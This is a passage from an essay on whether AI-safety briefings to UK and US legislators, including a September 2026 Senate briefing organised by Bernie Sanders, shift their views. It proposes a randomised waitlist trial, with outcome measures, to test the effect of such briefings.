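The figures don't show how much influence the meetings had. Many of the meetings may have had nothing to do with catastrophic risks, since ministers also have to discuss data centres, jobs and public contracts with technology companies. lgonza points out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and that ministers' diaries and briefings for backbenchers aren't directly comparable. The records also omit informal contacts and meetings with special advisers, so both sides probably had more access than the records show. ControlAI, for example,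 has briefed the prime minister's office.

If a second informed adviser can keep a biased one honest, as the cheap-talk model predicts, the number of independent experts a minister hears from matters more than the number of meetings with companies. The UK government can get technical advice from its own AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Backbenchers have no comparable staff, so a briefing from ControlAI may be one of the few long conversations they have about AI.

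American lobbying is larger still. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, although they covered many subjects besides AI. ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefing Congress, according to lgonza. Technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 elections, partly to unseat politicians they considered not supportive enough of AI. A member of Congress who believes everything in a briefing might therefore still have a strong reason to keep quiet.

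### The Sanders briefing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a one-hour private briefing on AI for senators of both parties. The announced speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

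The briefing did not prompt the bill, which Sanders and Casar had already announced by 4 September, as Irwin reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). Sanders organised the briefing himself, so his existing concern about AI explains both. At most, the briefing could have changed what other senators thought of his proposal.

Those senators had already heard a good deal about AI that month. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on social media that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that within days, dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. Sanders cited Coxon's post in his invitation to the briefing, as Curi reported in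 *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026).

Other legislation was under way before the briefing. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation, according to sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On 15 September, the day before the briefing, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

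Three days after the briefing, Tegmark told Fox that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026). He may have been right, but he was one of the briefing's announced speakers, and Coxon's post could have had the same effect.

The visible results were modest. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The stall doesn't show that the briefing failed to persuade anyone. It may have come too late, because Congress had almost no time left to act before the November elections.

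The senior Democrat on one House committee was unconvinced by the warnings, telling Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it could "do that work for me", so staff wouldn't have to learn the subject. Briefing every member may be a poor use of time if most would prefer to rely on a few colleagues who understand AI well.

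Congress became more active after the elections. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their vote (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By 4 December there were three serious proposals for a regulator with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The incidents, the voters, the change of party control and three years of briefings may all have contributed. Because they affected much of Congress at the same time, Congress's later actions alone cannot show how much each contributed.

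### A trial of AI briefings

An organisation that can't brief everyone at once could randomise the order without denying anyone a briefing. With a list of 600 legislators, for example, it could invite 300 at random now and the other 300 after six months. Just before the second round, an independent group would ask all 600 to sign the same statement. News such as Coxon's post would reach both groups equally.

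This design's weakness is that most legislators may decline the invitation. Suppose a third accept, and a briefing raises the share of them who sign from 30% to 48.5%. Averaged over everyone invited, that gain of 18.5 percentage points falls to about 6. If 5% of those who decline would sign anyway, a trial with 300 legislators in each group would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

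The organisation could instead invite all 600 and randomise the 200 who accept, meeting 100 of them straight away and 100 after six months. The comparison would then reflect the full gain of 18.5 points, and the chance of detecting it would rise to nearly 80%. ControlAI held more than 160 UK meetings in 16 months, so a trial of this size is realistic. It would measure the effect only on legislators willing to meet, but those are the only ones a briefing can reach directly.

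During the six months, the waiting group should get a briefing on a different technical risk, such as engineered pathogens. Otherwise the first group might sign partly because they liked the people who briefed them and wanted to help them. The two groups could swap subjects later. The organisation should hand the random assignment and the analysis to outside researchers, who would publish their plan in advance.

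Signatures should not be the only outcome.

| What to measure | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | A short test that includes the best arguments against the briefer's view | After one week and six months |
| Belief | Estimated chances of several disasters, only some of them involving AI | Before the briefing, then after one week and six months |
| Public position | Signing a statement that an independent group sends to everyone | At six months |
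| Work on the issue | Questions, speeches and amendments, judged by people who don't know who had which briefing | Throughout the six months |
| Willingness to pay a price | Support for a measure that the legislator's party leaders oppose | Throughout the six months |

The comprehension test's questions about opposing arguments would show whether the briefers had informed their audience or only won it over to their side. The public record covers every legislator, so the researchers would still have some data on those who refused to fill in a questionnaire.

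Spillover would be harder to deal with, especially if García Martínez is right that support spreads between colleagues. One solution is to run the trial in several legislatures. In half of them, chosen at random, the researchers would first brief a quarter of the willing legislators, and in the other half they would first brief three-quarters. If legislators who were still waiting signed more often where most of their colleagues had been briefed, the difference would measure cue-taking. US state legislatures would suit this design because there are many of them and ControlAI has already approached so many UK parliamentarians.

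Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026. They plan to bring in developers, independent experts and government officials to brief lawmakers (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Zelizer ran his trials from inside a caucus with a much narrower subject. The new caucus could also test whether its briefings work, by randomly choosing which members outside the caucus hear from the experts first.
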